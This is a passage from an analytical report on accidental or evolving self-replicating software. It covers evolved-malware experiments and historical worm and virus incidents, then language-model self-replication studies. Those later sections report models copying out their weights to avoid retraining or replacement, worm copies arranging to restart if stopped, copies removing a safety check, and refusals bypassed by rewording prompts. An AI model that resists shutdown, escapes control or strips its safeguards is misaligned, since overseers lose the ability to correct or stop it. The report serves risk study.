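### Breeding variants of the Bagle worm

A year after the conference, Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues (2009) reported in *Evolvable Malware* that they had evolved malware. They studied Bagle, a family of worms that spread by email from 2004. Because small changes easily break machine code, they described each worm as a list of 14 attributes, such as the date on which it stopped working and the subject line of its emails. A genetic algorithm recombined and mutated these lists. Other software was meant to turn the finished lists back into programs.

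The researchers selected candidates for reproduction by how closely their lists resembled those of known Bagle worms. Whether a worm could spread played no part. After 500 generations, average resemblance was between 79 and 96 per cent for the worms used in scoring, and between 42 and 61 per cent for worms the researchers had withheld. They took matches with the withheld worms as proof of evolution, since nothing had steered the search towards those worms in particular.

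That proof is weak because the algorithm drew its values from a library meant to contain every value the Bagle family could use. It could therefore recreate a withheld worm by combining attributes the researchers had already collected, but it could not invent a fifteenth attribute or a new method of spreading.

Noreen and colleagues also scanned a sample of the resulting files with two antivirus products. One detected 99 per cent of them. The other missed 59 per cent, which the researchers counted as evidence that they had evolved unseen malware. But a scanner may also fail to flag a file because the file no longer works or was never harmful. The researchers acknowledged that only running the unknown variants could show whether they were malware, and they restricted the study to known ones. The experiment shows that a computer can shuffle the settings of a worm family under human direction,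 but it provides no evidence of a new ability.

### A virus with a genetic code

Of these attempts, the one in *Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2011) came closest to Ray's digital organisms. It was a self-copying program for ordinary Windows computers that stored most of its code in a language less easily broken by mutation than machine code. Each byte stood for a simple operation, and a table translated it into machine instructions when the program ran. There were 256 possible bytes but only 49 operations, so several bytes could stand for the same operation, and some mutations had no effect. The genetic code is redundant in the same way, with 64 three-letter words of DNA for 20 amino acids. Sperl also built mutation into the copying process, so the program did not depend on rare hardware errors to mutate.

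Selection can remove the variation that further evolution requires. In the first long experiment, Sperl found that all the copies were identical after some hundreds of generations. A mutation had disabled the operation that produced mutations, and since most other copies had damaged offspring, the line that copied itself perfectly took over. If mutation ruins half of a program's offspring, a line without mutation that loses none doubles relative to it in every generation. Even if the line without mutation starts as one copy in a million, it makes up half the population after 20 generations.

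Sperl responded with a program that looked for identical copies and deleted some of them. Other "guard" programs already closed copies that crashed, got stuck in loops or ran for too long. Much of the selection therefore came from rules that Sperl had written, and natural selection for faster or better copying was weak. In the next experiment, which lasted an estimated 400 to 600 generations, 100 sampled copies differed from their ancestor by 192 mutations on average. Many of these mutations were in unused parts of the file. Sperl explained two of the others, and both were neutral, including one that allowed three additional characters in the names of new files.

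Sperl tested whether the table had helped by comparing how many mutations had accumulated in active code and in padding, the unused bytes where mutations do no harm. The baseline was the same comparison for a self-copying program from 2005, written in ordinary x86 code. Estimates of how well programs tolerate mutations vary widely, mainly because they measure different things.

| Source and type of code | Kind of change | Share tolerated |
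|---|---|---|
| Iliopoulos and colleagues, x86 code | Mutations in general | Fractions of 1% |
| Sperl, x86 code | Mostly changes at single points | 11% |
| Sperl, code with a translation table | Single-bit changes | 42% |
| Schulte and colleagues, ordinary programs | Copying, deleting or swapping whole pieces | 37% |

Sperl's figure for x86 code is based on only ten mutations. The figure for the table uses a padding rate of 0.092, but the paper's counts give 0.062, which would raise the share of mutations tolerated from 42 to 62 per cent. The table probably made the program more robust, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

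W32/Flibi, a virus built on this kind of table, applied the idea outside the controlled experiment. *Flibi night* (Ferrie, 2011), a Microsoft researcher's analysis, found that its mutations were still often lethal because they could damage the file's header. A preview version could not run on computers where Windows applied memory protection to all programs, and it crashed on newer versions of Windows, whose list of system functions had changed. An evolving virus would have to adapt to environmental changes like these, but Flibi's author dealt with both by rewriting the code.

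The virus's author also added later improvements by hand. Ferrie (2011) reported in *Flibi* that a new version could copy short pieces of other files into itself, which might occasionally introduce new behaviour. It could also carry inactive code that a later mutation might activate. The part that translated the table was still ordinary machine code, so mutations there were often lethal, and defenders could use that part to recognise the virus.

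Neither of Ferrie's analyses reports a Flibi lineage that gained a new ability outside the laboratory. Ferrie thought good general-purpose detection could wipe out the virus before it changed beyond recognition. He also expected random deletions to eventually reduce the virus to the minimum code needed for copying, and a user would then have to start each copy. That would repeat the loss of unneeded code seen in Tierra.

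Sperl called the development of new functions the most important open question. Iliopoulos and colleagues had proposed a route that relied on calls to Windows functions. Sperl judged that such calls could hardly evolve in this system, because each one needed the right number of inputs and an entry in the file's own list of functions.

### Which obstacles a person could remove

Several obstacles to malware drift result from how people design computers. A self-replicator doesn't have to use fixed addresses, numeric operands or an instruction set in which most changes are harmful, and Ray and Sperl both found ways around these. A programmer can also supply mutations where hardware makes almost none, and keep them away from the most fragile parts of a file. So it was reasonable for Farmer and Belin to expect that somebody would create a virus with a robust capacity to evolve. But only the outcome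 would be accidental, because that person would have supplied the variation on purpose.

It would be very hard for an ordinary worm to acquire such a design by itself, because it would need a new encoding and a working translator at the same time, and either is useless without the other. However, people can unintentionally remove some of the brittleness. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe viruses written as macros, small programs inside documents, in which error handling meant for another purpose let the program continue past corrupted commands, so more damaged copies survived.

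Other obstacles would remain in any language. Errors in whatever reads and carries out the code will usually be fatal. Where most mutations are harmful, selection also favours copies that mutate less. Antivirus software could partly counteract this, much as Sperl's clone-deleting program did, because exact copies are the easiest to recognise. But a copy can escape recognition if a few irrelevant bytes change, so antivirus software would favour copies that look different long before it favoured any with new abilities.

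The hardest obstacle is the large gap between the ability to spread and the ability to learn. A tolerant language lets a program survive more mutations, but it does not create a series of useful steps between the two abilities. The experiments produced much smaller changes, such as repaired faults and lost functions, under conditions much more favourable than a real worm would meet. Purely accidental drift might therefore keep a worm in circulation a little longer or let it run on a few more machines.

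## The record of worms and viruses since 1980

Networks have carried self-copying code and data for more than four decades, and faulty hardware, buggy software and clumsy repairs have altered some of it. No laboratory could afford to test accidental change on this scale. The record contains several cases of runaway copying and many accidental variants, but no variant that began to learn.

### The ARPANET collapse

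On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, became almost unusable for several hours, though nobody had attacked it. Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, traced the failure to three versions of a single status report, which the network's nodes kept passing to one another. This is the known incident that comes closest to a self-propagating program arising without an author.

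Each node was a small computer that did the job of a modern router. At least once a minute it reported on its neighbours and the delays on the lines to them. A node that received a new report sent it to all its neighbours, so the report usually reached the whole network within about a tenth of a second. To keep old reports from circulating, every node numbered its reports from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. The others passed on a report only if its number was later than that of the last report they had accepted from the same node.

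Because the numbers wrapped around from 63 to 0, the software treated one number as later than another if counting forward to it took fewer than 32 steps. By this rule 5 is later than 60, because counting from 60 to 5 takes nine steps. When two numbers were exactly 32 apart, the larger counted as later. A node could send at most a dozen reports a minute, so the numbers took more than five minutes to repeat, and the old reports should have disappeared long before then.

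Rosen reconstructed the failure as follows:

1. Node 50 sent out report number 44, which is 101100 in binary. Both node 50 and its neighbour, node 29, had hardware faults, and node 29 was dropping bits, which turned ones into zeros.
2. One of the two nodes had to send the report again and rebuilt it from a table in its memory. A checksum protected reports in transit, but the software did not check the table every time it read from it. A dropped bit turned 44 into 40 (101000), and another turned 40 into 8 (001000).
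3. All three numbers were now in circulation. By the rule, 40 is later than 8, 44 is later than 40, and 8 is later than 44. Every node therefore accepted each report in turn and passed it on.
4. Handling the reports had high priority, and it left the nodes with too little processor time and memory to keep their lines open.

The reports kept circulating even though node 50, which had produced them, was off the network throughout the outage. Restarting a single node did not help, because its neighbours sent it the reports again. Within an hour the engineers had devised a patch that made every node ignore reports from node 50, but distributing it took several more hours because they could control the nodes only through the failing network. Rosen notes that restarting all the nodes at the same moment would have ended the problem at once.

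Two numbers can never form such a cycle, but about 26 per cent of all sets of three do (10,912 out of 41,664). Having three in circulation together was the unusual event. The engineers decided to stop treating a number exactly 32 steps ahead as later. That removes only 992 of the cycles, but these include every cycle that two dropped bits in succession can produce.

The reports loosely met the conditions for natural selection. The nodes copied them, each copy kept its sequence number, and that number determined whether the next node would accept the copy. But the number had only 64 possible values, and nothing else in a report affected its spread. None of the three versions could permanently replace the others, because each displaced one and was displaced by the other, as in the cycles among evolved Core War programs.

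The reports contained no instructions. The nodes' software did all the copying, so no change to a report could have given it a new way to spread, or any way to sense or remember. The computer scientist Peter Neumann, quoted by Motherboard, called the result "a naturally propagating, globally contaminating effect". For a program to arise entirely without an author, the corrupted data would have to be code that the receiving machines run.

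### Worms that got away from their authors

A program can copy itself out of control even when its programmer means no harm. Fourmilab's *The Animal Episode* quotes a story about ANIMAL, a guessing game on an early computer system. Its programmer wanted other people to play, so he made the game copy itself into another directory each time he ran it. Eventually every directory on the company's system contained a copy, and employees who moved to other divisions took the game to the machines there.

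In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe worms they wrote at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to use idle computers at night. Each worm consisted of segments on separate machines, which regularly exchanged signals to show that they were still running. When one segment stopped signalling, the others searched for an idle machine and sent it a request to load a copy of the program. The machine had to accept the request, so these worms did not break into computers.

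One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and the next morning they found dozens of crashed machines. When they restarted one, it ran briefly, loaded the worm and crashed again. They suspected that a copy had been damaged on its way between machines, so that its start-up code no longer worked. The worm could then never gain a working new segment, and the surviving segments kept searching for one. Some of the machines were behind locked doors, but the two researchers had built in a message that ordered every segment to stop. The message stopped the worm, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

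If Shoch and Hupp were right about the cause, a random error had made the worm more destructive but also unable to grow. Worms could also multiply without any damage to their code. If someone briefly disconnected the cable between the segments of a two-segment worm, each segment treated the other as dead and started a replacement, which produced two complete worms. Shoch and Hupp added more checks and a program that monitored the worms' size. After that, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

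Robert Morris, a graduate student, wrote the program that disabled many university computers in autumn 1988. Spafford reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that it appeared on the evening of 2 November, broke into machines through flaws in the utility programs of certain Unix systems, and copied itself to thousands of them. The disruption lasted many days.

Much of the damage came from a misjudged precaution. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but administrators could have kept it out by faking a yes, so Morris made about one copy in seven stay even when the answer was yes. If a machine received 70 copies an hour, about ten more would stay every hour, until it had no processor time left for anything else. Morris did not expect so many copies, but he wrote the code that made them, and it did not change as the worm spread.

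### Viruses that changed by accident

Macro viruses, which live inside documents, came much closer to the conditions for drift. They were among the most common viruses in the late 1990s. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, Chess compares machine code to an eggshell, which cracks under pressure, and macro viruses to a lump of clay, which only changes shape.

Bontchev, in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, attributes macro viruses' tolerance of damage partly to error handling. Also, Microsoft Word read macros line by line, so a corrupted line did no harm unless Word reached it. Virus writers had also often pasted the copying code into several macros, any one of which was enough to copy the virus. Chess reports that virtually all of the more than 70 variants of a virus called NPAD came from simple corruption. NPAD survived because about half of its 100 lines belonged to its payload, the part that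 does something other than spread, and the payload seldom ran.

Viruses could also lose whole macros. Because of a bug, the Rapi virus failed to copy some of its macros when a user saved a document in the ordinary way. The smaller set still spread, soon lost more macros, and stabilised at three per document instead of the original seven. The programs in Tierra had also shrunk, but selection played no obvious part in Rapi's case. Virus Bulletin's *Macro Viruses* (1999) adds that some of these "devolved" viruses could no longer replicate.

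Antivirus software created further variants. For example, if a computer infected with a virus called Concept then caught another called Dzt, Dzt would overwrite one of Concept's macros with its own macro of the same name. A scanner that could detect only Concept would delete that macro along with the rest of Concept, but leave Dzt's other macro, which could spread by itself.

Other viruses picked up new parts. Cebu's author wrote it to copy every macro in a document, apparently assuming that the only macros there would be the virus's own. A customer of Bontchev's company tried to remove it with ScanProt, Microsoft's antivirus tool, which also consisted of macros. Cebu then copied ScanProt's macros into documents all over his system. A more widespread virus, CAP, could take up macros from other viruses because of a quirk in Word that CAP's author had not foreseen. Bontchev warns that such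 a virus might begin to delete files on certain dates, although its author never intended it to. This is quite close to the mechanism that Iliopoulos and colleagues proposed a decade later, in which a virus gains working functions from its surroundings.

Microsoft caused the most drastic change. Word 97 used a new macro language and could not run macros written in the old one, so it translated them automatically when it opened an older document. It also translated viruses, which could then run in Word 97 although the originals could not. *The Macro Virus infestation* traces one of these, a version of the Wazzu virus, to a test release of Word 97 in which a block on known viruses did not yet work. The translated virus spread around the world, and an infected document was on Microsoft's website for at least several days.

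Even so, few translated viruses became established. About a thousand viruses in the old language existed when Word 97 came out, but Bontchev, in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, counts only five translated ones reliably in circulation by June 1998. He suggests this was because organisations were slow to adopt Word 97, its built-in protection stopped the most common viruses, and encrypted viruses never survived translation.

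Neither Bontchev nor Chess reports an accidental variant that spread better than its parent where both could run. Chess does describe how one might arise, using a hypothetical virus that displays a silly message every March, so that its victims notice it and remove it. If a harmless macro with the right name happened to replace the one that displays the message, the altered virus would attract less attention and should spread better. But Chess expected the most significant new viruses to come from people who wrote them on purpose.

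The few figures on how common each virus was support his view. According to Softpanorama, a personal website, Concept was the main problem in June 1996, Wazzu in December 1996 and CAP in June 1997. These were separate viruses, each written by a person. NPAD, which had dozens of accidental variants, stayed at a fairly constant level and never became a big problem. The translated Wazzu is a partial exception, since it reached computers that its parent could not. But it did so through a translator that Microsoft had designed to keep programs working, and it behaved in much the same way as before.

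### Worms that carried viruses

Two pieces of malware can also combine into one. The antivirus company Bitdefender examined ten million infected files and found 40,000 in which a virus had infected a worm or another hostile program (*Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat*, 2012). In one pair, the virus Virtob had infected the worm Rimecud. Bitdefender thinks most of these hybrids arise spontaneously, when a virus attaches itself to a worm's file as it would to any other program. If the worm then copies that file to another machine, the virus travels with it, so the combination is heritable.

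The count does not give the number of separate accidents, because a single hybrid that copied itself 1,000 times could supply 1,000 of the files. It also does not measure how fast the hybrids spread. Bitdefender claims in its announcement that they "can spread more rapidly", but does not compare their speed with that of the original worms and viruses. A news report, *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms creating new form of malware* (2012), found no evidence that a hybrid does more damage than its two parts would do separately on the same computer, but described it as plausible that the virus travels more easily this way. The worm probably gains nothing, since it carries a second piece of code that antivirus software may recognise. A hybrid could therefore spread better than the virus it came from but worse than the worm.

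These hybrids gained thousands of bytes of working code in one step. Virtob could attach itself to Rimecud because somebody had written code for attaching it to programs. Ordinary learning software contains no such code, so it could not attach itself to a worm in the same way. A virus might infect a program that learns, such as a spam filter. The two would then run side by side, but what the filter learned about spam would not help the virus spread.

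### Changes that authors programmed

Polymorphic malware, which is programmed to rewrite itself in each copy, produces far more variants than accidental changes do. Bontchev lists several ways macro viruses do this, including adding lines that do nothing and giving variables random names. A virus that gives 20 variables random eight-letter names has about $10^{226}$ possible versions ($26^{160}$), all of which do the same thing.

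Defenders can often reverse such changes. If a scanner replaces the first name it finds with 001, the second with 002 and so on, all $10^{226}$ versions become identical. Szappanos (2002) calls this normalisation and notes that virus scanners had used such techniques for years.

Polymorphism also provides less material for evolution than the enormous number of variants suggests, because copies pass on very little of their variation. If a copy escapes a scanner because of the names it happens to have, its offspring choose new names at random and lose the advantage. Accidental changes are rare but heritable. A corrupted line in NPAD, for example, stayed in all later copies unless another error changed it.

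Malware called "self-learning" has usually learned less than the term suggests. Some malware collects information and uses it according to fixed rules. The Morris worm, for instance, guessed users' passwords and tried them on other machines. It learned only in a limited sense, because it could not discover new ways to break in. Other malware improves because its authors send it new versions over the network.

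In 2018 IBM researchers demonstrated DeepLocker, a program that released its hostile code only after a neural network recognised the intended victim. They had trained the network beforehand, and it did not continue learning. Before the recent appearance of malware that consults a language model while it runs, no worm known to have spread widely had improved its own methods through trial and error.

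### How outbreaks end

An outbreak grows as long as each infected machine infects, on average, more than one other before somebody cleans it. If that average starts at two, it falls below one when more than half of the potential targets have a patch or already have the worm. Growth can stop simply because too few uninfected targets are left, but the worm remains on the infected machines. Cleaning a machine does not prevent reinfection if it remains vulnerable. For example, the Slammer worm existed only in working memory, so a restart deleted it, but an unpatched machine could catch it again soon afterwards.

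Patches block the route a worm uses to enter. A software change can eliminate a whole family of viruses at once, as when Word 97 stopped running macros written in Word's old macro language. A later update to Word 97 blocked the usual way macro viruses copied themselves into documents. According to Bontchev, no virus translated from the old language could replicate after that.

A worm can last for years where people do not install updates. Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and it blocked access to Microsoft's update service and to security companies' websites. It was still common more than a year later, which Impulse Gamer attributes to users' reluctance to update their systems. Security companies were still finding it more than a decade after its release, as one would expect if owners replace vulnerable machines only gradually.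 If 30 per cent of a million such machines disappeared each year, about 28,000 would remain after ten years.

Outlasting the defenders, the fifth step in the chain, is therefore more likely than it might seem. But the survivors remain mainly on neglected machines, where little changes. A worm there has plenty of time but few situations in which learning would help it spread.

### What follows from the absence of a case

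The Morris worm made many people watch for self-copying programs. In the 38 years since then, nobody has documented one that arose without an author and spread between machines. If such events happened independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in 38 years would be $e^{-38\lambda}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a conventional upper limit on the rate:

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{38} \approx \frac{3}{38} \approx 0.079,$$

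or roughly 8 per cent a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. The true rate may be zero, which would fit the record even better. But the limit by itself is not very reassuring, since a rate of 8 per cent a year would mean a 55 per cent chance of at least one case within ten years. The limit also covers only the appearance and spread of such a program. The chance that it would go on to become intelligent must be smaller, and the laboratory evidence suggests that it is very much smaller.

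For malware drift, there is also no known case if the accidental change has to add a new ability, and the limit is the same. If the translated Wazzu virus counts, there is one case, and the limit rises to about 12 per cent.

The calculation relies on assumptions that are hard to defend, and the limit changes a great deal when they change.

| Assumption | Upper limit on today's rate |
|---|---|
| Constant rate, people recognise every case | 0.08 a year |
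| Constant rate, people recognise half of all cases | 0.16 a year |
| Constant rate, people recognise one case in ten | 0.79 a year |
| Risk grows by 20 per cent a year, people recognise every case | 0.50 a year |

It is especially doubtful that people would reliably recognise a self-propagating program that arose without an author. An analyst who finds an unknown worm will assume that somebody wrote it, and Chess notes that antivirus software cannot distinguish random corruption from a deliberate change. If a stray script filled a folder with copies of itself, the owner would probably take it for a fault and delete it. Accidental changes within a known family are easier to recognise because analysts can compare a variant with its parent, which is how they attributed so many NPAD variants to corruption.

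A constant rate is also unlikely, because the internet of 1988 was tiny. If the number of machines grew by 20 per cent a year and the risk per machine stayed the same, the whole period would be worth only six years of evidence at today's size, which would not rule out a rate of one case every two years. But the risk per machine has probably fallen, since operating systems now protect memory better and Word no longer runs unknown macros without a warning. Nobody has measured how far these two trends offset each other.

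Above all, the internet has changed, and 38 years without a case are weak evidence about software that did not exist for most of them. If a kind of program had been in use for only three years, the absence of cases would rule out only yearly probabilities above 63 per cent. The inference is weakest for accidental release, because AI systems that can operate computers on their own have existed for only a small part of the period.

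## Programs built on language models: tests and incidents

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. With tools for running commands and permission to act in steps, it becomes an agent that can write a program, read the error message and try something else. Its developers have already given it the general ability that stray code would have to evolve, so an accidental release depends mainly on whether the agent copies itself and whether the copies keep running.

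Copying a model mostly means moving files. A full copy consists of the weights (the billions of numbers set in training), the harness (the software that lets the model run commands) and the prompt (the text that tells the model what to do). The weights take up nearly all the space. One model from the 2026 tests has about 119 gigabytes of weights, more than 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm, and ran on two expensive data-centre processors.

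Many agents send text to a model on a company's servers and act on the reply, so they don't hold any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent made with OpenClaw, a framework for such programs, is defined by small text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. An agent like this could copy itself to almost any computer without moving a model. But every copy would depend on the company that runs the model, and the company could close the account the copy uses.

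### Models told to copy themselves

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The researchers had told both models to replicate, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. In one scenario the model had to copy itself before somebody shut it down, and in another it had to make a copy that would make further copies. The models also did things nobody had asked for, such as stopping programs that got in the way and restarting the machine. With only ten trials, a model that succeeds in five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

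*Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a commentary on this study, accepts that agents can copy themselves onto other file systems, but asks which kinds of self-replication should count as crossing a red line. The same question applies to the Fudan group's larger study of 2025, which found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. One model with 32 billion weights succeeded in 70 per cent of its attempts, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model had direct access to the target machine. On the internet, an agent would have to get that access first.

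Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tried to cover the missing parts in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute. The tasks test whether a model can obtain resources, get hold of its weights, start a copy on new hardware and keep it running for a long time. None of the five leading models they tested was yet a credible threat, though the models managed many of the parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of independent tries will meet it. RepliBench also scored the parts separately, and a model that completes each of ten independent steps 90 per cent of the time will complete all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

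The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that success rates in its self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025, but notes that real conditions are harder than controlled tests. Air and colleagues add that the Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

This last finding matters as much as the scores when judging the risk of an accident, because a model that can copy itself on request may never do so otherwise. Researchers have seen models try without being told to, but mostly in situations designed to provoke such attempts. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. In other tests,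 leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when researchers told them that they would be replaced.

A third experiment more closely resembles an accident. Researchers gave models access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. Starting more copies of a busy program is a normal way to handle a heavy load on a cluster, so a model could start too many without trying to escape. The copies would still run on machines the operator controls, and the operator could delete them.

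### Breaking into the next machine

In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested breaking in and copying together. They told each model to break into a server with a planted weakness and install a working model there, along with its harness. Only Alibaba's Qwen models were self-replicators in the strict sense. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

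| Model | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copy installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | Its own | 47 | 19% |
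| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | Its own | 48 | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which a model refused the task. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7 per cent of all runs. But refusals are weak protection against someone who wants a worm, since Air and colleagues could often avoid them by rewording the prompt, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

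The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy, using the larger Qwen model and a different weakness at each stage. The model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts on the first server, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. With one attempt at each stage, it would complete a chain of three about once in 900 tries. The smaller Qwen model nevertheless completed such a chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It started from a single prompt and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

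An outbreak grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy. A copy with a success rate of 33 per cent therefore needs at least four targets, and one with 6 per cent needs at least 17. In the experiment, the prompt named each target, and every target had suitable processors, one easy weakness and no defences. The targets also stored their login details where real web applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck on the internet would probably be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

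### The Toronto worm

A group led from the University of Toronto built a prototype worm that uses a language model to examine each machine and work out an attack for it, rather than relying on a fixed list of attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the worm spread through an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. The worm spread because the group had designed it to, not by accident.

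The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. On average, it identified the weaknesses of 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The paper gives the share of the network that the worm broke into as 73.8 per cent, but that is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weaknesses it had identified; the share of all 33 is 70 per cent. The longest lines of copies had seven generations.

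Guan and colleagues report that 44 per cent of attempts to break in succeeded. Their counts for the individual machines give a lower figure of 34 per cent, or 337 successes in 996 attempts. Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88 per cent of the time. Most failed break-ins came from mistakes in the code the model wrote, and the worm made up for them by trying again. At 44 per cent per attempt, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 82 per cent of the time. Some machines were much harder to break into, including one where the worm succeeded only once in 54 attempts.

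The worm's high success rate at copying itself depended heavily on tools that packed the program, installed what it needed and started it. The researchers wrote these tools because, during development, the model kept making errors when it had to set up a copy from scratch. The model had to step in only when the tools failed. The main runs also did not test whether the worm could move its language model, because all copies used a shared pool of processors outside the network. In a separate test on machines with their own processors, the worm installed a working model along with its other software in 22 of 32 attempts.

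The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness, every machine could reach every other, and none had antivirus software. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because its model had to process hundreds of requests for each target. The number of copies also grew roughly linearly at first, whereas a self-replicator with plenty of easy targets should grow exponentially. Perhaps later copies had mostly difficult machines left to attack.

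A laboratory mistake showed how hard such a worm could be to remove. The researchers accidentally included a file of the network's administrator passwords in the worm's code. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, and it used the passwords to take over the network again. The researchers left this run out of their results. In two other runs, copies set their machines to restart them if somebody stopped them, although they had not been instructed to do this. The worm never got out of the test network, because the barriers around it ran on a level of the system that the copies could not reach.

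### What the copies learned and what they passed on

The worm learned by keeping notes, and its language model's weights did not change in any of these runs. It recorded what it had found on each machine and which approaches had failed. The harness put the relevant notes into later prompts, which changed how the model acted. Without the notes, the next attempt would start from the model's original abilities.

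This kind of learning can go beyond the training data. Three machines had weaknesses that became public only in April and May 2026, after the developers had finished training the model. The harness gave the model published information about these weaknesses, and the model broke into the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. An ordinary worm would have needed an update from its author to do this, but here too the researchers had built the system that looked up the information.

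Learning in the weights would mean changing the model's numbers, as training does, so that the model and every later copy had the new skill. The researchers did not tell the worm to do this. Such training may not require enormous resources. Guan and colleagues cite a study that improved the performance of a model with 32 billion weights by more than 40 per cent in eight hours on one data-centre processor, using methods that included self-training. A spreading agent would need a suitable processor, examples to learn from and a reliable way to tell whether the new weights were better, because training could also damage the general ability that makes the agent dangerous.

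The copies did pass on some of what they learned. A new copy received its parent's knowledge of which targets remained, and all copies shared the passwords they found. Useful knowledge could therefore reach the whole population at once, while a mutation in an ordinary virus reaches only that virus's descendants.

Some copies also had different code from their parents. The worm contained a safety check that stopped it from running outside a virtual machine. On two operating systems the check failed by mistake, so new copies shut down as soon as they started. Several times, the parent found the check in the new copy's code, removed it and started the copy successfully. A copy with edited files could pass the edit on to its own copies. Guan and colleagues report these cases as anecdotes and did not measure how many generations kept the edits.

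The model read an error message, located its cause and changed that part of the program, so its edits were far more likely to work than the random copying errors in earlier malware. This removes much of the brittleness that Ray saw as the main obstacle to evolution in ordinary machine code. But selection had little time to act on these edits, because an average run reached only about five generations before the researchers erased the population.

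### Spreading without a data centre

Most household devices could not run any of the models that copied themselves in these tests. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a report on whether a model could still spread through cheap, poorly secured devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes several separate tests. In one, a model with 9 billion weights set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers divided a model with 26 billion weights among 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word).

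At that speed, an attack like the Toronto worm's would keep the boxes busy for about four and a half days per target, assuming 300 requests and a 500-token response to each. This is consistent with the estimate of two Anthropic researchers, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), that such a worm would take days to copy itself.

Anthropic also tested whether a model could spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an openly available model with 744 billion weights, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was much too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a different model, with 8 billion weights, on each device. None of the other openly available models completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Each device had an unprotected maintenance connection,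 so GLM-5.2 did not have to break in. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that Anthropic calls these results an upper bound and says, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

No model small enough to fit on the devices could therefore organise the spread. Very small models can also be unreliable. Saxton put one with a billion weights, which took up only 768 megabytes, on a cheap computer that controls part of his house. He gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist.

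According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic projects that small models could catch up and replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, less than three months after the report, if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even if the trend continues, it does not show that a small model could replicate autonomously on devices with working passwords. Anthropic also acknowledges that the estimate of how far such a worm might spread is rough. It is based on one type of gadget and one botnet (a network of hijacked devices), Kimwolf, which people had used to control more than two million devices.

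Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the report an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). His scepticism seems fair for a worm made up only of small models. A mixed population is more plausible. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes Anthropic as suggesting that a swarm of different models on different hardware is the more realistic worst case. A large model on a hijacked server could direct thousands of weak devices, much as GLM-5.2 directed eight. Defenders might then stop most of the activity by finding the few machines powerful enough to run the large model.

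### Attacks and accidents outside the laboratory

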